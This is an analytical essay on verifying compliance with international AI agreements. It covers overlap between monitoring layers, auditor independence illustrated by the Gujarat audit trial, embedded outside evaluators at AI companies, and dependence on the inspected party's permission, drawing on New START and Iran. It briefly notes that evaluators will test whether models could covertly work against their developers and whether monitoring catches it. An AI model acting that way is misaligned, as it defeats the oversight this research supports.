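The table below applies the same tracing to the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose and shows where they overlap and what each one observes directly.

| Layer | What it takes from the declaration | Hardware it may share | What it observes for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The purpose of each job and where its model and data are in memory | The prover's own chips, and perhaps electricity meters | Code and data inside the chip, if the chip is secure |
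| Network taps | The code that the traffic should match | The secure cluster that analyses the traffic | Data passing between chips |
| Analog sensors and re-running | Code, data and saved results, and perhaps chip specifications | The same secure cluster and electricity meters | Power use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nothing, though staff may read part of it first | None | What staff saw at work |
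| Staff interviews | Perhaps the starting point for questions | None | What the same staff reveal |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Mostly the agency's own equipment | Communications, computer systems and what human sources know |

All three technical layers use the declaration, but to different degrees. Re-running depends on it most, because the verifier has nothing to run without the prover's code, data and saved results. A tap or a meter produces readings whatever the prover declares, but the verifier needs the declaration to interpret them.

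The chip layer's evidence is the hardest to trace, because it leads back to the chip that signed the record. Malicious startup software could falsely report that it is the approved version, so an outside check may require inspectors to take apart a sample of chips and scan the memory that holds the software. The verifier also needs to know that the approved software was running all the time, not just during checks, and Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters as one way to check this. If meters are used, a prover that tampered with them could weaken both the chip layer and the sensor layer.

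Separate checks may also rely on the same chip specifications. If a chip designer working with the prover understates how fast a chip can run, every calculation of what the data centre could have done will come out too low. The verifier can compare the chip with others whose speed it knows, or measure a sample in the laboratory.

Baker and colleagues would let taps and sensors use the same secure cluster for analysis. A fault in that cluster could set off alarms in both layers, in which case the second alarm might add no evidence to the first. Suppose each layer raises an alarm in 50 percent of violating cases and 10 percent of complying ones, so each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 5. Suppose also that a cluster fault sets off both alarms in 5 percent of all cases, and that the layers otherwise err independently. Both alarms then sound in about 26.3 percent of violating cases and 5.3 percent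 of complying ones. The likelihood ratio for the pair is still 5, even though only half of each layer's false alarms come from the cluster.

Building a second cluster with different chips and software would remove much of this overlap. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that tests of whether a model is allowed could run on separate hardware and use different test data. The different data matter because two clusters using the same test questions will both miss whatever those questions don't cover.

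They also say that taps placed further from the chips might serve more as a supplement to re-running than as an independent guarantee. A designer who installs only those taps should not count them as a full extra layer.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence can all rely on the same few engineers. Intercepted messages and access to computer systems are more independent, though a prover that knows about them can plant false information. For checking that declared runs took place as described, it seems safer to count about four separate sources: the chips, the external devices with their shared cluster, the staff, and technical intelligence. Fewer sources can reveal hidden data centres, because meters and taps at declared sites do not measure activity elsewhere.

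### Pooling the evidence in one office

Someone has to see all the evidence to notice when different pieces come from the same source. MIRI's draft treaty, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, gives this job to an Information Consolidation division within a new international agency. The division would receive what states learn through their own national technical means and keep confidential channels open for whistleblowers, who could remain anonymous. Its analysis could lead the agency's Executive Council to ask for more information or propose an inspection of a suspicious site.

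There is a strong case for pooling information. Baker and colleagues point out that a third-party verifier would lack the intelligence capabilities of major states, though intelligence sharing could help. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) describes how analysts compare information from different sources to resolve ambiguities and combine it into a broader picture. The CIA did not share some of its early warnings about the source Curveball with analysts at other agencies, and the division chief who heard the most serious warning didn't know how much depended on Curveball.

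Pooling also means that all the evidence passes through one office. In December 2002, the CIA did bring the two sides together, and an officer who distrusted Curveball argued with an analyst who believed him. The analyst's view prevailed, partly because the official who had called the meeting regarded her as the authority on the case. Two other CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" with doubts about his reliability (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). If one office reads every finding and settles on an explanation early, it may interpret each new finding to fit, as analysts did with the wall.

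Secrecy makes tracing even harder. Intelligence agencies protect their informants, so they may send the division a conclusion without saying where it came from. Under the draft treaty, a whistleblower can report to the agency or to a member state. If an engineer does both, the same account could reach the division once as an anonymous whistleblower report and again as another country's secret intelligence. The division could not see that both came from one person, because the protections that make people willing to report also hide their identities.

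As a compromise, a few trusted officers could learn enough about informants to tell the analysts whether two reports share a source, without revealing who it is. States might refuse even this, in which case the division should treat reports of unknown origin as possible repeats and so assign them a much lower likelihood ratio.

Teams studying different evidence could record their conclusions before seeing anyone else's, so that the division receives separate judgements and can keep the dissenting ones on file. Woolf separates analysis from evaluation, the essentially political decision about whether the evidence amounts to a violation. The draft treaty keeps some of that separation, because the division analyses and the Council decides, but the Council will need to see how many first observations the analysis rests on. When the division learns that a source is a fabricator, it must also be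 able to find and correct every assessment that used him, which the Pentagon service's notice of May 2002 failed to achieve.

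## Checking that the layers are run by separate people

Two checks can use separate instruments and still fail together because the same people control them. If one contractor employs both the inspectors who read a data centre's activity logs and the technicians who read its electricity meters, a director of that firm can silence both teams, although the logs and the meters have nothing else in common. A designer can look for such links by asking six questions about every layer:

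- Who appoints the people who run it?
- Who pays them, and does the amount depend on what they report?
- Who trains them?
- Who supplies their equipment and software?
- Who can dismiss them, or decline to hire them again?
- Who gains if they report nothing?

The answers can reveal several common causes of failure. In collusion, the checker and the prover agree to hide something. In capture, the checker gradually comes to share the prover's interests without being bribed, perhaps in the hope of a job with the prover. Shared suppliers and trainers can make layers fail together even if everyone is honest. A firm that sells meters to one team and log-reading software to another can give both the same wrong figure for a chip's speed, and inspectors who took the same course may all overlook the same trick.

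If two layers have separate managers, the prover has to corrupt both managers, and each attempt increases the risk that somebody will report it.

### The Gujarat trial

A trial in Gujarat, a state in western India, measured how much these arrangements matter. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

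Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, followed 473 plants for two years. They left the system unchanged for about half of them, chosen at random, and changed four things for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
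4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The colleges held a different class of licence and never audited plants of this type, so they had no clients among these plants to protect.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced their emissions.

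Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found the same result when they compared each firm only with itself. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone repeats the readings. The package also didn't eliminate false reporting. In the reformed group, 39 percent of audits still put particle levels just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

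### What carries over to auditors of AI developers

Conflicts of interest work much the same way in any industry, so it would probably help if someone other than the developer chose the auditor and paid them a fixed fee. Repeating checks at random should also work for tasks with a definite answer, such as counting chips, reading a meter or re-running part of a training record.

These methods suit judgements about a model's behaviour less well. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, using the same standard procedure. There is no standard procedure for finding out whether a model would deceive its developer, so two honest teams might disagree. Paying auditors according to how well their findings matched a second team's would penalise auditors who found something the second team had missed.

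Random assignment also needs a large supply of auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, had announced outside evaluation programmes that named six organisations between them. An AI developer also risks more than a textile factory does by letting in an auditor it didn't choose, because the auditor might leak designs worth billions of dollars.

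The biggest difference may be in the penalties. In the year before the trial, the Gujarat regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about 10 percent of the plants. Honest reports presumably changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could act on them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its "four layers of controls and audits". They are better described as levels of supervision, because each mostly watches the ones below it:

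1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

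The company helps appoint the people at every level. It employs the staff at the first two, picks its own auditor and designates the board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint a common auditor, and there is no single testing method. The wording on auditors does not specify who pays them or who can end their contract, so presumably the company can do both. A committee truly independent of management could make those decisions instead, which would bring the scheme closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

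A second weakness would remain even if the auditors were honest, because they assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". If the controls don't cover some danger, the internal team, the auditor and the committee can all truthfully report that the controls work.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four levels. They use "will" when they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings could create another common cause of failure, because if the companies jointly write the standards that all their auditors apply, any omission will recur at every company.

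### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, before releasing it.

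Anthropic started with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

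The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, is weaker on who pays the evaluator and who gains from its silence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and that the two have had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, including holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture might meet that condition and still risk losing a good deal of business by publishing an awkward finding.

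In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess how models behave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well the company monitors them.
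- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The four outside organisations' tasks overlap a little, especially Apollo's and METR's, but they mostly examine different questions, and few of those questions get a second independent answer. METR also works at both companies, so a flaw in its methods could affect its assessments of both.

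The pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one lasting six weeks. An evaluator that wants a second contract has some of the incentives that auditors in Gujarat had under the old system, even if nobody pressures it. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

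OpenAI also influences what its staff can contribute. It selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

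The number of evaluators matters too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory. He says that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners. Rotation makes capture less likely because nobody stays long enough to become a colleague, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

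### When more checkers make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could reduce security in three ways, which the later literature calls common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

A common-mode error defeats all the guards at once. For example, a corrupt guard could help the attackers. Suppose each guard has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, one corrupt guard is enough to let attackers past everyone, and each honest guard independently misses an attack 20 percent of the time. Attacks then succeed about 20.8 percent of the time with one guard, 5.9 percent with two and 3.7 percent with three. A fourth guard raises the figure to 4.1 percent, because the added risk of corruption is greater than the reduction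 in missed attacks.

An inspector can normally silence only one team, but an inspector who knows how the whole regime works could tell the prover where all the regime's gaps are. A designer should therefore not give every team full details of the others' methods.

Social shirking means that people relax because others are also checking. The CIA division chief who heard that Curveball might be a fabricator gave the warning little weight because he assumed there was plenty of other reporting. Shirking has to be severe before adding a second team does more harm than good. If a team working alone misses 20 percent of violations, and two teams that know about each other miss 40 percent each, only 16 percent get past both, provided their errors are independent. The pair does worse than the single team only if each misses more than about 45 percent. Randomly repeating some of each team's work, as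 in Gujarat, is one way to keep people careful.

In overcompensation, people take more risks because they feel protected. A developer might train a more dangerous model because four levels of control are in place. If better checks reduce the chance of missing a dangerous fault from 20 percent to 4 percent, the developer would have to take five times as much risk to cancel the benefit. A company that trusted its auditors completely might make even that large a change.

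In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested the argument by simulating a simple security system as the number of guards grew. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. Matthew Bunn also replied to Sagan, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In the guard example, the best number of guards is three, but this depends heavily on the chance of corruption. Common-mode errors deserve the most attention, because a 1 percent chance of one was enough to make the fourth guard harmful, whereas the other two effects need large changes in behaviour.

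### Inspectors from a rival or from an international body

When states make an agreement, they also have to choose who inspects. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used Uppsala University's data to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states used inspectors from the other side 95 percent of the time and inspectors from an international institution 4.9 percent of the time. Treaties among more states used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time.

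Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections. Their figures show which inspectors states chose but don't measure which kind catches more violations. The six questions help with that comparison.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, checking that no truck carried a banned missile out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government appointed and paid its own inspectors and had a strong interest in catching the other cheating, so the inspected side would have found them hard to win over. The disadvantage of relying on a rival's inspectors is that other countries can dismiss the rival's accusations as political. A government may also keep quiet about a finding that would spoil another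 negotiation.

Findings from an international body are harder to dismiss, but its members may include the state it is inspecting and that state's allies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to request special inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They therefore propose that unusual computing readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

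Pay could make capture a serious problem. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes to work for one of those companies has a reason not to offend it. The chemical weapons body limits its staff to seven years, which keeps them from becoming entrenched but also removes experienced people and forces everyone to look for another job.

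The two kinds of inspector also tend to use different methods. International bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as rival inspectors do. However, in the data, only treaties between two states protect national technical means from interference (ten clauses) or ban concealment (seven clauses). Negotiators of an AI treaty among more than two states would have to add such protections if they wanted states to keep watching each other.

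Checking that separate people run the layers would be worth the effort. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would run a global monitoring network and send inspectors to investigate anomalies, so one director might be able to stop both checks. A rival state runs its own satellites and intelligence agencies, and its incentives are roughly opposite, because a rival is more likely to accuse too readily and an international body is more likely to hesitate. The two are therefore less likely to ignore the same violation.

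### Who would run the six AI layers

The table below applies the questions to the layers that Baker and colleagues propose.

| Layer | Who would run it | Who could silence or mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Whoever approves the chips' system software, normally the vendor | The chip's designer or manufacturer, or anyone who obtains the signing keys |
| Network taps | The verifier's technicians and analysts | The makers of the taps, or prover staff who route data around them |
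| Analog sensors and re-running | The verifier's analysts, possibly the same ones | The makers of the meters, or the operators of the secure cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | An office run by the verifier, using what the prover's staff report | The prover's managers, through loyalty or fear |
| Staff interviews | The verifier's interviewers, questioning the same staff | The prover's managers, who may coach the staff |
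| National intelligence | Agencies of a rival state | That state's leaders and, for human sources, the prover's managers |

A designer can separate the two layers of external devices fairly easily by buying taps and meters from different manufacturers and having different teams analyse the data. An international body could run one layer and the rival state the other. The chip layer is harder to separate, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and one of them may be in the prover's country.

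Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence all rely on the same staff for information, but different people run them, and staff loyalty affects each somewhat differently. A loyal engineer who is a poor liar will never contact the whistleblower office but may give something away under questioning. An intelligence agency can offer money or a new life abroad, which might persuade somebody who would not use an official channel.

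These differences help less than they seem to. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all violations involve ordinary staff, and each of the three methods misses 20 percent of those. In the other half, the prover has picked its staff for loyalty, so whistleblower programmes miss 98 percent, human intelligence misses 90 percent and interviews miss 70 percent. The average miss rates are then 59, 55 and 45 percent. If the methods were independent, about 15 percent of violations would escape all three. In this example about 31 percent do, and a prover that always picks loyal staff escapes all three 62 percent of the time.

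Against such a prover, the three checks together do little better than interviews alone, which miss 70 percent. The verifier can reduce the dependence on loyalty by choosing the interviewees itself and including contractors and former employees.

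## Checking which layers need the inspected party's permission

Layers with separate instruments and managers can still all stop at once if the prover withdraws its cooperation. Suppose six layers each miss 20 percent of violations and err independently, so that together they miss about 6 in 100,000. If five of them need the prover's permission and the prover refuses it, the remaining layer misses 20,000 in 100,000.

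An access assumption is what the prover must permit, supply or leave alone for a mechanism to work. Inspectors need the prover to permit a visit, which includes issuing visas and letting their aircraft land. Analysts who re-run part of a training job need the prover to supply code and data. Satellite operators need the prover only to leave the satellite alone and not hide what is on the ground.

Mechanisms fall into three kinds:

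- Some need continuing consent. The prover can end inspections, interviews, data exchanges and re-running at any time by saying no.
- Some need consent once, at installation. Sealed cameras, power meters and network taps can then keep recording without further permission.
- Some need no consent. A state can photograph sites from orbit, intercept messages and recruit informants whatever the prover wants.

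Installed devices often still depend on the prover's cooperation. Baker and colleagues expect that many taps and meters would have no internet connection, so that they could not easily leak secrets or receive a command to sabotage the site. Someone would then have to visit the site to collect the readings, and the prover could refuse the visit. A device that transmits its own readings avoids this problem, but it gives the prover more reason to fear leaks and sabotage.

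### The refusal test

A designer can find out how much a regime depends on permission by working through a refusal in advance:

1. Suppose the prover refuses all cooperation from tomorrow.
2. For each claim, list the mechanisms that would still work and estimate how long the verifier's older information would stay useful.
3. Ask how soon the verifier would notice the refusal.
4. Decide how strongly the refusal would count as evidence of a violation.

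Fixed dates make a refusal easy to notice. If a report is due on 1 March and does not arrive, the verifier knows the next day. A meter that transmits every hour would give faster warning, though the verifier would have to rule out a fault. If the verifier only has a right to inspect on request, it cannot notice a refusal until somebody makes a request.

Baker and colleagues say that a verifier could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural breach. In *Inspections without Inspectors* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), Morić and Korda argue that on-site inspections rarely uncover direct violations and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better indicator.

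How much the verifier learns from a refusal depends on what else could explain it. In an invented example, a violator refuses 60 percent of the time and a complier 3 percent. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability of violation from 5 percent to 51 percent. If the two states are in a crisis and 40 percent of compliers would also refuse, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises to about 7 percent, so the verifier learns almost nothing from the refusal even though it loses most of its checks, as it does in the first case.

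### New START from 2020 to 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both sides had to keep consenting to its 18 yearly inspections, its twice-yearly data exchanges, and the notifications each side sent when it moved or changed its weapons. By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

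Article X of the treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other monitoring systems, known as national technical means. This rule went back to the first arms control treaties of 1972. Negotiators left the term undefined, which protected intelligence methods and kept each side unsure of what the other could see.

Inspections stopped first, when both governments paused them in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors. According to TASS's *FACTBOX*, Russia's foreign ministry said that sanctions had blocked its own inspectors' flights, visas and payments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the State Department replied that Russia had everything it needed to inspect American sites. Because the two governments had agreed to the earlier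 pause, neither had clearly refused inspections until Russia's notice.

The data exchanges stopped in 2023. Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia would suspend its participation in New START, and Russia missed the data exchange due on 1 March. It also refused to meet in the treaty's consultative commission, where the two sides would normally have discussed such a dispute. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks. The US State Department, in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), called the suspension legally invalid. The United States withheld its own data, notifications and inspections in return, so one side's refusal stopped these checks in both directions.

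Satellites and other intelligence kept working. In January 2025 the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but it was less sure about warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the department's finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. The difference makes sense because inspectors used to count the warheads on missiles, while a satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot normally show how many warheads are on the missile inside.

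Morić and Korda conclude that remote monitoring could detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection. Inspections had stopped almost five years earlier, so two years better describes the time without data exchanges. Their conclusion is also stronger than the evidence supports. As far as anyone knows, Russia did not attempt a large violation, so the satellites were never tested against one. American analysts were also still relying on what they had learned about Russian bases from nine years of inspections, and that knowledge goes out of date.

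The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) confirms that its terms allowed no further extension. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year. Six days after the treaty expired, Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would observe them as long as the United States did (CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). New START's ban on interfering with satellites has also lapsed, so even the checks that needed no consent now have less legal protection.

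### Iran from 2021 to 2026

Iran withdrew its permission in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted in a 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA's cameras kept running for a while, but Iran held the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras. The cameras needed Iran's continuing permission, because Iran could withhold the footage and later remove the equipment.

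Ordinary inspections continued, and until June 2025 inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on the 13th, the United States later joined in, and the visit never took place. After the strikes Iran stopped letting inspectors into its nuclear sites. They have since returned to a few, including the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but not to the main enrichment sites.

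As a result, the agency lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where declared material is, which saves inspectors from measuring it all again. Its last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, was 440.9 kilograms. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this figure is for 13 June 2025 and is not a current inventory. The agency also cannot locate about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Even if Iran let the cameras back, they could not show what happened in the missing months, so inspectors would have to find and measure the material again.

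Satellites have been much less help here than in Russia. Pictures show vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium. But inspectors do not know exactly where the new plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, as Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*. Uranium is harder to track by satellite than a missile silo, which takes months to dig and stays where it is, because a few hundred kilograms could travel in an ordinary lorry.

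On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, which is different from having evidence of diversion. The agency's board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The board could act on Iran's refusal without proving that any uranium was missing.

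Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and, like the 2025 strikes, it followed findings by the IAEA. A state that had hidden nothing might also keep inspectors out under such a threat, so the refusal is weaker evidence of concealment than it would be in peacetime. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has proposed a gradual return of inspectors, but Iran has ruled out regular monitoring for now.

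The United States has tried a method that needs no permission, offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the reward could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for the United States, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi had to reassure Iran that inspectors would protect confidential information. Using one layer can therefore make the inspected party less willing to permit another.

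### Why states may refuse the most useful layers

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for such refusals in their work on why arms control is rare. Their argument, which War on the Rocks applies to AI, runs roughly as follows:

1. A state will limit itself only if it can tell whether its rival is doing the same.
2. If it cannot tell from outside, it needs access that the rival has to grant.
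3. Access that reveals compliance can also reveal weaknesses, which the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war.
4. The rival will refuse access if the danger outweighs what it gains from the agreement.

An agreement therefore needs a level of access that reassures the verifier without endangering the prover, and there may be no such level. Suppose a verifier insists on detecting 80 percent of violations. Satellites alone would detect 30 percent, adding power meters would raise that to 60 percent, and adding records of what the chips did would raise it to 90 percent. If the prover will accept meters but considers the records too dangerous, the two sides have no deal, even though both might prefer one.

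Both cases give some support to the third premise. When Putin suspended New START, he complained that the Americans wanted to defeat Russia while trying to reach its nuclear facilities. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Each government had other reasons to refuse and risked little by blaming the inspectors, but Iran had at least seen military action follow inspection reports twice. However, Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of helping an enemy choose targets. Revealing a weakness matters less if the state can still retaliate after an attack.

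The difficulty also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missiles with biological weapons. Fixed missile silos are easy to recognise and mostly separate from civilian life. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

Large data centres fall in between. They are industrial sites that need a lot of power and cooling, but one cluster of chips may serve customers, scientists and the military. A monitor who checks a training run there could also learn how quickly the state can bring computing into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Declarations of how chips are used contain a company's models and algorithms, so Baker and colleagues consider them much more sensitive than declarations of who owns the chips. Checks inside the chips or on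 their traffic reveal the most about what the chips did, and a prover will probably resist them the most.

### Better analysis detects more and leaks more

Satellites, sensors and automated analysis let a verifier learn more with fewer visits. War on the Rocks accepts this but argues that software that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records can also find things the prover never agreed to reveal.

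For example, a laboratory might report only that each month's computing was within the rules. Over a year, those reports could still show how often it runs large experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases to estimate when the next model will be ready. The verifier can also store the data and analyse it again in five years with better software, so the prover has to judge what a future system might infer.

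If negotiators respond by sharing less, the verifier is less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access. The article therefore argues that regimes should have "filterability", meaning that the prover can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore information they don't need is not enough. The article describes the possibility of achieving this for AI computing against a hostile state as conjecture.

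### Ways to reveal less

Confidential computing comes closest to filterability, because only the result of a test leaves the chip. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The testing program can let a verifier run a model without reading its weights, and the prover can inspect the program beforehand. This should greatly reduce what any one test reveals, but it does less to limit what patterns across many tests reveal, and the doubts about chip security still apply.

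Managed access limits what inspectors see. Baker and colleagues note that the host's representatives accompany nuclear inspectors throughout a visit, and the host can cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. This works well if inspectors only need to count objects. It is harder in a data centre, where the evidence is in the computation and hiding a company's algorithm may also hide a violation.

Morić and Korda propose replacing visits with "cooperative technical means", in which states help each other monitor from a distance. A verifier would choose a missile silo and give the other side a time window to open the silo door while a satellite passed over. States could also put identification codes on mobile launchers and uncover the warheads on a missile so that a satellite could count them. The pictures would not distinguish real warheads from decoys, but they would give an upper limit on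 the number of real ones.

Arms control has relied mainly on remote monitoring before. The United States never ratified the SALT II treaty of 1979, but both sides observed it until 1986, checking compliance with satellites and other intelligence instead of on-site inspections. A government could now use commercial satellite images to publish evidence of cheating without revealing what its own satellites can do. But commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres have not shown whether open submarine tubes contained missiles or just protective seals. By 2019, American military satellites were capable of a resolution of 10 centimetres or better.

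Morić and Korda accept that their scheme would at first detect less than inspections do. It still needs consent every time, because somebody has to open the silo door. But consenting is less of a burden for the prover, and everyone can see a refusal as soon as the door stays shut.

### The permission column for the six AI layers

The table below applies the refusal test to the layers that Baker and colleagues propose.

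| Layer | Permission at installation | Continuing permission | What would remain after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | To use chips with the features and approved software | To hand over certificates and allow checks for tampering | No new certificates, though a licence lock could disable the chips |
| Network taps | To attach the taps | To let the verifier read and analyse the logs | Taps that may keep recording but that the verifier cannot read |
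| Analog sensors and re-running | To attach the sensors | To release readings and supply code, data and saved results | Rough estimates of power use made from outside |
| Whistleblower programmes | None | To let staff meet the verifier regularly | Staff who find their own way to make contact |
| Staff interviews | None | To make staff available | Former staff and others who have left the country |
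| National intelligence | None | None, though it works better if the prover does not interfere | Almost everything, unless the prover starts hiding more |

If the inspected party withdrew its permission, only national intelligence would continue more or less intact. One layer instead of six would check the claims about declared data centres, plus any reports from a few brave employees. The verifier would notice the withdrawal quickly if certificates, readings and staff visits all had fixed dates.

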